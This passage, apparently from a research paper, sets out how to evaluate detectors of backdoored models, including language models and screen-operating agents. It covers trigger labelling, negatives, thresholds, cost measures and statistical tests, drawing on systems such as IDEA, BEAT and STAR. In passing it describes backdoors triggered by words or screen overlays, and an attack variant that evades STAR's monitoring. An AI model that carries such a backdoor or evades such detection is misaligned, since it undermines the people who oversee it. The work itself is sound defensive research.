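The ranking depends on the ASR as well as the label. X's detection rate is 0.05 higher than Y's on fired inputs and 0.80 lower on unfired ones, so counting all triggered inputs puts X ahead only if the ASR is above 0.80/0.85, or about 94%. An evaluator who tests only strong backdoors may never notice that the two labels can rank the detectors differently.

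Evaluators can also count unfired inputs as negatives. The next table assumes that each detector receives 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean inputs and flags 1% of the clean ones.

| Treatment of the 200 unfired inputs | X: TPR | X: FPR | Y: TPR | Y: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.95 | 1% | 0.90 | 1% |
| Positives | 0.78 | 1% | 0.90 | 1% |
| Negatives | 0.95 | 2.5% | 0.90 | 15.8% |

Y's 180 alarms on unfired inputs are correct detections in the second row and false alarms in the third.

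Yi and colleagues weakened backdoors by reducing the number of poisoned training examples from 50 to 10. The ASR fell, but BEAT's AUROC stayed above 99%. They counted every prompt with a trigger as a positive, so BEAT apparently also recognised triggered prompts that the model refused. This is plausible because BEAT measures the trigger's effect on a separate harmful request. The experiment would not have revealed this ability if they had counted only successful attacks.

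Some evaluators assign one label to a whole group of inputs. Gao and colleagues, testing a class-specific backdoor, treated images of ships and trucks as clean even when they contained the trigger, and used triggered images only from the classes meant to activate the backdoor. But about a fifth of the triggered ship images also activated the backdoor, and an alarm on one of those would have been correct.

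### Followed and ignored steps

*IDEA* labels a triggered step "followed" if the screen-operating agent carried out the attacker's action and "ignored" if it did not. Its main results count only followed steps as positives, but it also reports how often the detector flagged ignored steps at a 1% target FPR. The last column below combines the rates for followed and ignored steps.

| Attack | Followed steps, out of 1,000 | TPR on followed steps | Ignored steps | Alarm rate on ignored steps | TPR if all count |
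|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 998 | 1.000 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Popup | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0 | – | 1.000 |
| TypeText | 858 | 0.999 | 142 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Grounding | 908 | 0.962 | 92 | 0.943 | 0.960 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 981 | 0.898 | 19 | 0.547 | 0.891 |

The label hardly changes IDEA's results. Even on Adaptive-Blend, where IDEA leads the Mahalanobis screen by only 0.898 to 0.891, counting all triggered steps would probably not reverse the ranking. IDEA's first stage is the same screen with a looser threshold, and it flagged only 61% of the ignored steps. The stricter Mahalanobis screen could therefore flag at most about 61% of them, for a TPR of no more than 0.886.

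But many of the ignored steps were near misses. On Grounding, a step counted as followed only if the click landed within 2% of the screen's width and height from the target point. Counting any click inside the trigger's box would reduce the ignored steps from 92 to 3. On TypeText, the agent had to type the attacker's text exactly. A separate check of the same backdoor, with different software and a less strict rule, gave an ASR of 98.8%. The high alarm rates therefore show that IDEA detects attacks that nearly succeed, but they are little evidence of how it responds to triggers that have no effect.

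A mistake in data collection provided a better test of that. When the researchers first tested IDEA on the new full-screen trigger, they forgot to shrink the screenshots as they had in training. The backdoor fired on none of the 1,000 triggered steps. IDEA flagged 7.3% of them, compared with 0.8% of 1,000 clean steps. After the researchers corrected the image size, the backdoor fired on 989 steps, and IDEA flagged 97.5% of those.

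In the first collection, an evaluator who counted every step with a trigger as a positive would have reported a TPR of 7.3% and called IDEA a failure. If the evaluator had counted only steps where the backdoor fired, there would have been no positives from which to calculate a TPR. IDEA's higher alarm rate on the unfired triggers also shows that a trigger can shift the agent's internal state without changing its action.

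### A success rule that recorded nothing

The success rule itself can be wrong. As a control, the researchers showed backdoored agents the triggers of other attacks. In one case, they showed the TypeText overlay to the agent with the Grounding backdoor. The original rule, taken from TypeText, checked for the attacker's typed text, so it recorded an ASR of 0%. But the overlay contained the icon that the Grounding agent had learned to click, and the agent clicked inside it on 89.9% of the 1,000 steps.

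IDEA flagged 89.6% of these steps. All of these flags were false alarms under the original rule, but most were correct under the agent's own rule. An earlier version of IDEA's score had flagged only 0.6% of the steps. That looked excellent under the original rule, but it meant the earlier version missed nearly every fired backdoor. The two versions used different calibration splits, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

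The corrected rule still leaves some doubtful cases. IDEA flagged 92.5% of the steps where the agent clicked inside the overlay and 63.5% of the 101 steps where it did not. On those 101 steps, the trigger was present and had probably affected the agent's internal state, but the agent did not do what the attacker wanted. Whether those alarms are correct depends on which event the evaluator set out to detect.

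### Choosing the negatives

Negatives are usually clean inputs to the backdoored model, as in normal use. Their content matters because positives may differ from them in more than the trigger. Yi and colleagues used harmful prompts with a trigger as positives, and their negatives included both harmless prompts and harmful prompts without a trigger.

The negatives need to include harmful prompts without a trigger as well as harmless prompts. A detector that recognises harmful requests perfectly but cannot detect triggers would have an AUROC of 1.0 if all the negatives were harmless. If half were harmful prompts without a trigger, it would do no better than chance on that half, and its AUROC would fall to 0.75.

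The comparison in *IDEA* has a weaker form of this problem. Its triggered screenshots came from recorded tasks used to train the agent, while its clean screenshots came from other tasks. *IDEA* acknowledges that its data split does not remove this difference. Adding the trigger to copies of the clean test screenshots would remove the difference.

Running triggered inputs through a clean model tests whether a detector responds to the backdoor or only to the trigger's appearance. IDEA flagged 0.8% to 1.2% of triggered steps in this test across three triggers, close to its FPR of 0.6% on clean steps. ONION would fail the test by design because it would flag the same 87% of Yi and colleagues' prompts with the three-word trigger whether or not the model had a backdoor. If the negatives were these prompts run on a clean model, ONION's TPR and FPR would be equal and its J would be 0.

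The test means that an ONION alarm is no evidence that the model has a backdoor. ONION could still help an operator who knows that a model is backdoored and wants to block the trigger wherever it appears.

Unusual clean inputs are often the hardest negatives. All of IDEA's false alarms fall on the roughly 5% of clean steps that pass its first stage. It flags 12.5% to 16.5% of these steps, although its overall FPR is below 1%. Someone whose work involves many unusual screens could therefore have a false alarm rate far above the overall FPR.

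IDEA's apparent advantage also depends on the choice of negatives. On Grounding, the AUROCs of IDEA and the Mahalanobis screen differ by only 0.002 when all clean steps count as negatives, largely because these include the easy ones. Among the clean and triggered steps that pass the first stage, the AUROC is 0.987 for IDEA's second-stage score and 0.791 for the screen.

### Leaving out hard cases moves the threshold

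Unfired triggers and unusual clean inputs are both hard to classify, so leaving out either group can improve a detector's results. It also changes the best threshold. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 3 for fired backdoors, 1 for unfired triggers, 0 for ordinary clean inputs and 2 for unusual ones. Suppose also that the attack success rate (ASR) is 0.8 and 10% of clean inputs are unusual.

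| Cases in the test | J-best threshold | Best J | Threshold for 1% FPR | TPR at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fired; ordinary clean | 1.50 | 0.87 | 2.33 | 0.75 |
| Fired and unfired; ordinary clean | 1.36 | 0.74 | 2.33 | 0.62 |
| Fired; all clean | 1.56 | 0.80 | 3.31 | 0.38 |
| All cases | 1.42 | 0.68 | 3.31 | 0.31 |

Including unfired triggers as positives lowers the threshold that maximizes J because their scores are low, while including unusual clean inputs raises it because their scores are high. Evaluators who use different labels therefore report the best J at different operating points, even when they test the same detector.

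At a fixed FPR, changing which inputs count as positives changes the TPR but not the threshold or the false alarms, so the effect of that choice is easier to see. But a threshold set this way is very sensitive to unusual clean inputs. In the example, leaving them out when setting the threshold raises the TPR on fired backdoors from 0.38 to 0.75. If a defender used the resulting threshold of 2.33 on all traffic, the FPR would be 4.6% instead of 1%.

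### Making the results comparable

One remedy is to score every detector under each label. This shows whether the ranking depends on the label and prevents one developer's label from deciding the comparison. It requires running the model on every triggered input, including those a detector would have blocked, and letting it finish its output after a ConfGuard alarm. If the rankings disagree, the evaluator has to explain which one matters, or readers will pick the one they prefer.

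Reporting the alarm rates for fired, unfired and clean inputs separately is more economical. With the ASR, readers can then calculate the TPR under either label. They can also calculate how often an attack succeeds without an alarm:

ASR × (1 − TPR on fired inputs).

X lets attacks through on 4% of triggered inputs and Y on 8%, even though Y flags more triggers.

This number is also useful when an attacker accepts a lower success rate to avoid detection. Park and colleagues tested STAR against an attack that corrupts the start of the model's reasoning instead of the end. They seem to count only successful attacks as positives, since they call detection unmeasurable where the ASR fell to zero. On commonsense questions with Qwen3 8B, the ASR fell from 95% to 8%, and STAR detected 7% of the successful attacks at an FPR of 5%. On multi-step questions with Llama 3.3 70B, the ASR was still 60%,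 and STAR detected 0.3%. Both TPRs are very low, but about 7% of all attacks succeeded undetected in the first test and about 60% in the second. The second result is also an exception to the researchers' argument that evading STAR makes the attack fail.

Separate rates are less convenient than a single score, and there may be very few cases where the backdoor did not fire. *IDEA* had only 19 ignored steps on Adaptive-Blend. If a detector flagged 10 of them, the 95% interval for its alarm rate would run from 29% to 76%. Deliberately weakening the backdoor would provide more of these cases, but a detector might behave differently on the weakened backdoor than on the original.

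If a paper reports only the TPR on all triggered inputs, T, readers can still bound the TPR on those where the backdoor fired. If the ASR is a, that TPR lies between (T − (1 − a))/a and T/a, and between 0 and 1. In a side experiment in *IDEA*, for example, STRIP flagged 16.9% of all triggered Grounding steps. The attack succeeded on 90.8% of those steps, so STRIP's TPR on the successful ones was between 8.5% and 18.6%. The choice of which inputs count as positives therefore cannot explain the gap between STRIP's TPR and IDEA's 96.2%.

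A third option is to compare detectors only on cases that every definition labels the same way. The positives would be triggered inputs that produced the attacker's complete output, and the negatives would be clean inputs with normal outputs. This is useful for combining published results if per-input scores are available. But it leaves out the hard cases, so it makes detectors look better than they are and would hide Y's advantage on triggered inputs where the backdoor doesn't fire. A weak backdoor may also fire only on inputs where the trigger is especially effective, so the remaining positives can be easier to detect in one model than another.

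### Which label suits which defender

An operator who wants to stop harmful actions should count only fired backdoors as positives. If a trigger has no effect on an agent that can make payments, missing it does no immediate harm, while an alarm interrupts the user's work. The operator should still report alarms on unfired triggers separately, because when a language model samples its answers, the same trigger may fail on one attempt and work on the next.

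Someone who screens prompts before they reach the model needs the trigger label, since there is no output to judge yet. The trigger label also suits an investigator who wants to find attackers or collect examples of the trigger. Failed attempts are valuable evidence for the investigator, so Y would be the better detector.

The trigger label is less suitable if ordinary users can enter the trigger by accident. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which a common word such as "Trump" makes the model produce propaganda. It is better to label these cases by output, because blocking every prompt with that word would also block many requests that the model would answer normally. An operator who cares only about harmful outputs may also want to count those unrelated to a backdoor. IDEA excludes them because a clean agent will also obey some malicious pop-ups, and an alarm on one is not evidence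 of a backdoor.

A defender who wants to remove the trigger and still answer the request needs to know where the trigger is. This requires a separate test, because a detector can raise a correct alarm but point to the wrong place. IDEA caught 99.9% of followed TypeText steps, but the centre of the region it returned was inside the trigger's box in only 49% of those alarms. Measured location accuracy also depends on the rule for counting a location as correct. On Popup, the centre was inside the box in 99% of correct alarms, but the overlap between the region and the box never exceeded half of their combined area.

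## A procedure for fair comparison

Papers on backdoor defences have no common way of reporting results. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) surveyed 183 papers on defences of all kinds, nearly all from nine major security and AI conferences. ASR was the most common measure, but only about 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported it. About 48% of the AI conference papers and 39% of the security conference papers reported accuracy on clean inputs. For detection, papers variously used accuracy, precision, TPR, FPR, F1 and AUROC, and some used less common measures such as an "anomaly index".

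The survey also found that developers had mostly chosen their settings by experiment, without a clear strategy for unknown situations. Abad and colleagues used default settings in their own comparison of 15 defences, which they concede probably underestimated several of them. They recommend either using the defaults for every defence or spending the same effort on tuning each one. A detection threshold is also a setting, so the same rule should apply to it.

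### Six steps

1. State what the defender has and knows. This includes access to the model's weights or only its outputs, the number and source of clean inputs, and any examples of attacks. The statement rules out thresholds that the defender could not have chosen, and it tells readers when one detector had access that another lacked.

2. Choose which events count as positives and negatives, and set one or two FPR targets. These choices can reverse a ranking, so the evaluator should make them before seeing any results. The target also determines how much data the test needs. Brümmer and de Villiers (2013), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, a guide to software for evaluating speaker recognition, recommend enough data for at least 30 errors of each kind, both in calibration and in testing. At an FPR of 1%, 30 false alarms require about 3,000 clean inputs.

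3. Give every detector the same clean inputs and the same tuning effort. Effort here means the number of versions tried and the attacks used to choose among them. An older detector also needs a threshold rule that suits its score. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, compared methods for finding deliberately mislabelled training images. In an early run, they deleted the 2,728 images with the highest scores from an older method, SPECTRE, and caught 23% of the mislabelled ones. But SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class. The same number of deletions inside the affected class would have caught 81%. They discarded the early result and let SPECTRE delete an equal share of every class.

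4. Freeze the code, settings and thresholds, and write down when a run will be discarded, for example because the backdoor seldom fires. Otherwise an evaluator can keep adjusting the detector or dropping runs until the preferred method wins.

5. Score the test data once, one input at a time, using attacks that nobody used for tuning. A detector that sees the whole test set together could infer a good threshold from the mix of clean and triggered inputs. An operator who has to judge each request as it arrives could not.

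6. For each attack, report the ASR, and the TPR and realised FPR at the fixed threshold. Add the best-threshold result and the calibration loss, which is the difference between the two results. Publishing the score of every input lets readers apply a different threshold or label.

### Minimum and actual cost

Speaker recognition has a long tradition of reporting both results. The task is to decide whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. The evaluation plan of NIST (2024), the US standards institute that has run these tests since 1996, measures performance by a weighted sum of the two error rates:

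C = P_miss + β × P_FA, where β = (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − P_target) / P_target.

P_miss is 1 − TPR, P_FA is the FPR and P_target is the assumed prevalence. The formula is the expected cost from the earlier sections, rescaled so that rejecting every recording scores 1. NIST gives both errors a cost of 1 and uses prevalences of 1% and 0.5%, so β is 99 and 199 respectively. The main score is the average of the two results.

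For each recording, participants submit the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. NIST calculates the actual cost at a threshold of log β, which is the best threshold if the submitted ratios are correct. The minimum cost is the lowest cost that any threshold gives on the labelled test data.

Suppose that, with β = 99, a system misses 9% of the target speakers at the prescribed threshold and wrongly accepts 0.4% of the others. Its actual cost is 0.09 + 99 × 0.004 = 0.49. If the best threshold gives error rates of 20% and 0.08%, the minimum cost is 0.20 + 99 × 0.0008 = 0.28. The calibration loss is the difference, 0.21, so the system could make much better decisions from the same scores with a different threshold.

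Brümmer and de Villiers treat the minimum cost as a secondary measure. It is a reference for judging calibration, and it helps developers compare scores before they have worked on thresholds.

The minimum cost in the NIST plan uses one threshold for all recording conditions. A backdoor benchmark should likewise report the best result with one threshold for all attacks. This is stricter than the main comparison by Liu and colleagues, which gave TeCo a separate best threshold for each attack. Results with separate thresholds are a useful addition, because a large gap between them and the single-threshold result means that the best threshold varies by attack.

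Some related fields do not put the actual cost first. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), which describes a contest in detecting fake speech, uses the minimum cost as its primary measure and the actual cost as an additional one. *a-DCF* (2024) proposes a cost measure for speaker verification systems that must also resist fake speech. It acknowledges that operators must set the threshold before they see the test data, but reports only minimum costs.

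Backdoor defenders cannot use the NIST threshold directly, because estimating a likelihood ratio requires both clean and triggered inputs, and they have no triggered ones. They have to set a fixed threshold from clean scores and a target FPR, which makes the choice of measure for the calibration loss important.

Detector C from the earlier example had a target FPR of 5%. Its developer set the threshold on curated prompts that were too easy, so the FPR on real traffic was 12%. If 1% of requests are triggered and a missed trigger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 99/20, or 4.95.

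| Source of C's threshold | TPR | FPR on traffic | J | Loss in J | Cost | Loss in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated prompts | 0.80 | 12% | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Real traffic | 0.64 | 5% | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The faulty threshold looks nearly perfect when measured by J, and the correct one looks poor, because J is highest at an FPR of 16%. The correct threshold is nearly perfect when measured by cost. An evaluator should therefore calculate the calibration loss in a measure that reflects what the defender wants, and use the same measure at both thresholds.

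If the defender has an FPR limit but no estimate of how harmful each type of error is, the evaluator can compare the TPR at the fixed threshold with the TPR at the threshold that meets the limit exactly on the clean test inputs. For C, the fixed threshold appears better only because its FPR exceeds the limit.

A bad detector can have a small calibration loss. If its scores are useless and no input exceeds its threshold, its cost is 1 and its calibration loss is close to 0.

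### Comparing detectors at equal recall

Some evaluators fix the TPR, also called recall, and compare false alarms. This requires labelled positives, as Dey and Islam's study of an attack on CIFAR-10 illustrates. The attack changes 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels but not the images. A model trained on these labels classifies triggered trucks as deer or, in another version of the attack, triggered dogs as cats.

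Their own method, the prototype audit, compares each image with the typical image of every class, using features from a public image model that was never trained on the labels. They counted how many correctly labelled images each method would delete to catch 90% of the changed labels. They also measured what the audit caught at a threshold set without knowing which labels were wrong.

| | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
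|---|---|---|
| Clean images deleted at 90% recall, prototype audit | 69 | 2,082 |
| Clean images deleted at 90% recall, SPECTRE | 8,555 | 90% not reached |
| Recall at the threshold a defender could set | 91.3% | 67.7% |

The comparison at 90% recall describes almost exactly what a defender would get for trucks, but it implies that a defender would catch far more of the changed dog labels than they actually would. Dey and Islam defend the 90% cut as the right way to compare methods at equal protection, but say it is not an operating point. Both statements are reasonable. SPECTRE caught only 85% of the changed dog labels even after deleting half of every class, so the audit's scores are clearly better on that task, but a defender still needs to know about the 67.7%.

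They also trained new models on the remaining data, which tests a defence more directly than its detection score does. For dogs, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the audit (0.959 against 0.951). But when each method deleted the same number of images, the ASR after retraining was 67% with Confident Learning and 26% with the audit. For an inference-time detector, the closest equivalent to this ASR is the share of attacks that succeed without raising an alarm.

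### Yes-or-no verdicts and multiple thresholds

A detector that outputs only yes or no has one operating point, so an evaluator should compare other detectors with it at its FPR. If it flags 4% of clean inputs in the calibration set, the evaluator sets the other detectors' thresholds to target a 4% FPR, then compares all the TPRs on the test data.

The result may not hold at a stricter target. Suppose that at an FPR of 4%, the yes-or-no detector catches 80% of triggered inputs and the earlier example detector, with mean scores of 0 and 2, catches 60%. If the target FPR is 1%, the operator could act on a random quarter of the yes-or-no detector's alarms, which would reduce its FPR to 1% and its TPR to 20%. The example detector catches 37% at that FPR, so it is the better choice.

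The same calculation helps in judging published results. *IDEA* cites an earlier test in which a defence based on a language model caught 38% of attacks on screen-operating agents at an FPR of 28%. If that were the only operating point available, acting on a random one in 28 alarms would lower the FPR to 1% and the TPR to about 1.4%, barely better than flagging 1% of steps at random.

An evaluator can sometimes recover a score behind the verdict. In a side experiment, *IDEA* asked the agent's own model whether a screenshot or the proposed action was suspicious, and used how much more likely the model was to answer "yes" than "no" as the score. At a 1% target, this caught 48% of the Popup attacks and at most 3% of the others. Adding a score this way creates a new detector, so the evaluator should also report the original verdicts.

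Other detectors, such as DetectViT with its two scores and IDEA with its two stages, have several thresholds. The evaluator can do what IDEA does and fix all but the last threshold by a rule written in advance, then use separate clean inputs to set the last one so that the whole detector meets the FPR target.

An evaluator who uses two scores together can put both on a common scale, take the larger and set a single threshold for it. *IDEA* tried this with an early version of its score and the Mahalanobis screen. At a 1% target FPR, the combination caught 88.7% of fired backdoors on Adaptive-Blend and 83.4% on Grounding. Separate thresholds, each with half the allowed FPR, caught 83.4% and 80.1%. Part of the gain came from more false alarms, since the realised FPR was 0.8–1.1% with the single threshold and 0.6–0.8% with separate ones.

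The best-threshold result should vary only the final threshold. A search over every combination would give an advantage to detectors with more thresholds.

### Settings tuned on known attacks

A defender who has examples of old attacks can legitimately use them to choose a detector's settings if the test uses other attacks. *IDEA* shows that a choice made this way can fail when the new attack differs from the old ones. One simplified version of its score looks only for parts of the screen with an unusually strong effect. On the four attacks other than Grounding, this version caught 97.6% of fired backdoors on average, compared with 97.4% for the full score. A developer who had only those four attacks would have chosen the simplified version, but on Grounding it caught 43.5%, while the full score caught 96.2%.

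IDEA had committed in writing to stop trying new formulas, but it tried another after seeing poor results on Adaptive-Blend. It therefore tested the final formula again on two new backdoored models.

Before scoring any triggered steps from these models, they froze the formula and recorded a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code is edited. They also committed to reporting four scores on the same steps, whatever the outcome. For the first model, they fixed the attack and 4,000 clean steps before training.

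The first collection failed because the screenshots were the wrong size. Before repeating it, the researchers wrote down that they would change only the screenshot size, call the test inconclusive if the ASR was below 80% or fewer than 500 backdoors fired, and not try a third time. Without such rules, a reader could suspect that they had repeated the collection until IDEA did well.

| Share of fired backdoors caught at a 1% target | New full-screen trigger | Larger model, Grounding attack |
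|---|---|---|
| IDEA | 0.975 | 0.883 |
| Mahalanobis screen | 0.998 | 0.301 |
| Early formula | 0.228 | 0.948 |
| Strongest screen region only | 0.985 | 0.116 |

The screen, the early formula and the strongest-region score each beat IDEA on one model and do very badly on the other. The test covers only two models, so it is limited evidence about other attacks.

### The uncertainty of a difference

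When two detectors run on the same inputs, the evaluator should compare their decisions input by input. McNemar's test does this at fixed thresholds. Suppose detector A catches 92% of 1,000 triggered inputs and detector B catches 90%. A catches 40 inputs that B misses, and B catches 20 that A misses. The detectors agree on the other 940 inputs, so those inputs don't help show which detector is better.

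If the detectors were equally good, each of the 60 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would be about 1%. With a test that ignores the pairing, that probability would be about 12%. Running the paired test on the clean inputs shows whether A also raises more false alarms, in which case its higher TPR may come from a looser threshold.

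Bootstrapping works for other measures, including the calibration loss, as long as both detectors' scores for each input are resampled together. McNemar's test treats the thresholds as fixed, but a bootstrap can also resample the calibration set and recompute the thresholds in every round.

Resampling has to keep related inputs together. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) resampled speakers 1,000 times, keeping all of each speaker's test recordings together, because recordings compared with the same speaker are not independent. For an agent, the group could be all the steps from one app.

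None of this shows whether the result would hold for another attack, because 10,000 inputs with the same trigger and model still come from only one attack. To generalise to new attacks, the evaluator has to resample whole attacks.

Resampling attacks instead of steps gives a much wider interval for the main results in *IDEA*. At a 1% target, IDEA's average TPR over five attacks is 0.078 higher than that of the PCA residual, the next-best detector. The difference is 0.382 on Grounding and at most 0.006 on each of the other four attacks. Resampling the roughly 4,700 fired steps within each attack would give an interval of about 0.07 to 0.09 for the average difference. Resampling the five attacks gives about 0 to 0.23, because a third of the samples leave out Grounding.

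Five attacks are also too few for a simple count of wins to show which detector is better. If two detectors were equally good, one of them would still win on all five attacks 6% of the time. With six attacks, one would win on all of them 3% of the time. These calculations assume that the attacks are a random sample of those a defender might face, which a benchmark's selection rarely is.

A retrained model is a new unit too, even if the attack stays the same. Abad and colleagues repeated one attack on one model architecture ten times. Accuracy on clean images was stable for most defences, but the remaining ASR varied greatly for more than half of them. Such repetitions take a lot of computing time, and the whole study took more than 170 days of it. A benchmark with limited computing time may therefore do better to train more models and test fewer inputs on each.

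### STRIP and the main results of IDEA

*IDEA* reports results for 14 detectors in its main comparison and for four others, including STRIP, in a separate one. On the Patch attack, STRIP has a TPR of 0.937 at a 1% target. Inserting this figure into the main ranking, between the Mahalanobis screen at 0.999 and Cosine spectrum at 0.356, would be a mistake for the reasons given in the steps above.

| | Main comparison | Separate comparison |
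|---|---|---|
| Clean steps for calibration | about 600 | 1,000 |
| Division of the data | 20 random splits by app | one fixed split |
| Positives | only fired backdoors | all triggered steps |
| Clean steps for testing | 6,255 over all splits, 1,526 of them distinct | 1,000 |

Counting only fired backdoors as positives could change STRIP's TPR on Patch by at most 0.002, because only two of the 1,000 triggers failed to fire. This choice could matter much more on TypeText, where 142 did not fire, for a detector that caught a substantial share of the steps.

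The calibration and the data split are a bigger problem. STRIP raised 11 false alarms on 1,000 clean steps, which gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 2.0% for its FPR. Its TPR comes from a single threshold, while the main results average over 20 thresholds. STRIP also blends each screenshot with clean ones from the calibration data, so a fair test would have to reserve part of STRIP's share of that data for blending.

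Changes of this kind can have a large effect. On Grounding, the Mahalanobis screen caught 87.7% of fired backdoors on an earlier single split of the data, but 53.2% on the 20 stricter splits, with the same attack and model. The screen's result on Patch hardly changed, but that does not show how much STRIP's result would change.

To rank STRIP, the researchers would have to run it on the same 20 splits with the same clean steps and count only backdoors that fired. Until then, its score of 0.937 is good evidence that it can detect the Patch trigger, but its rank among the other 14 detectors is unknown.
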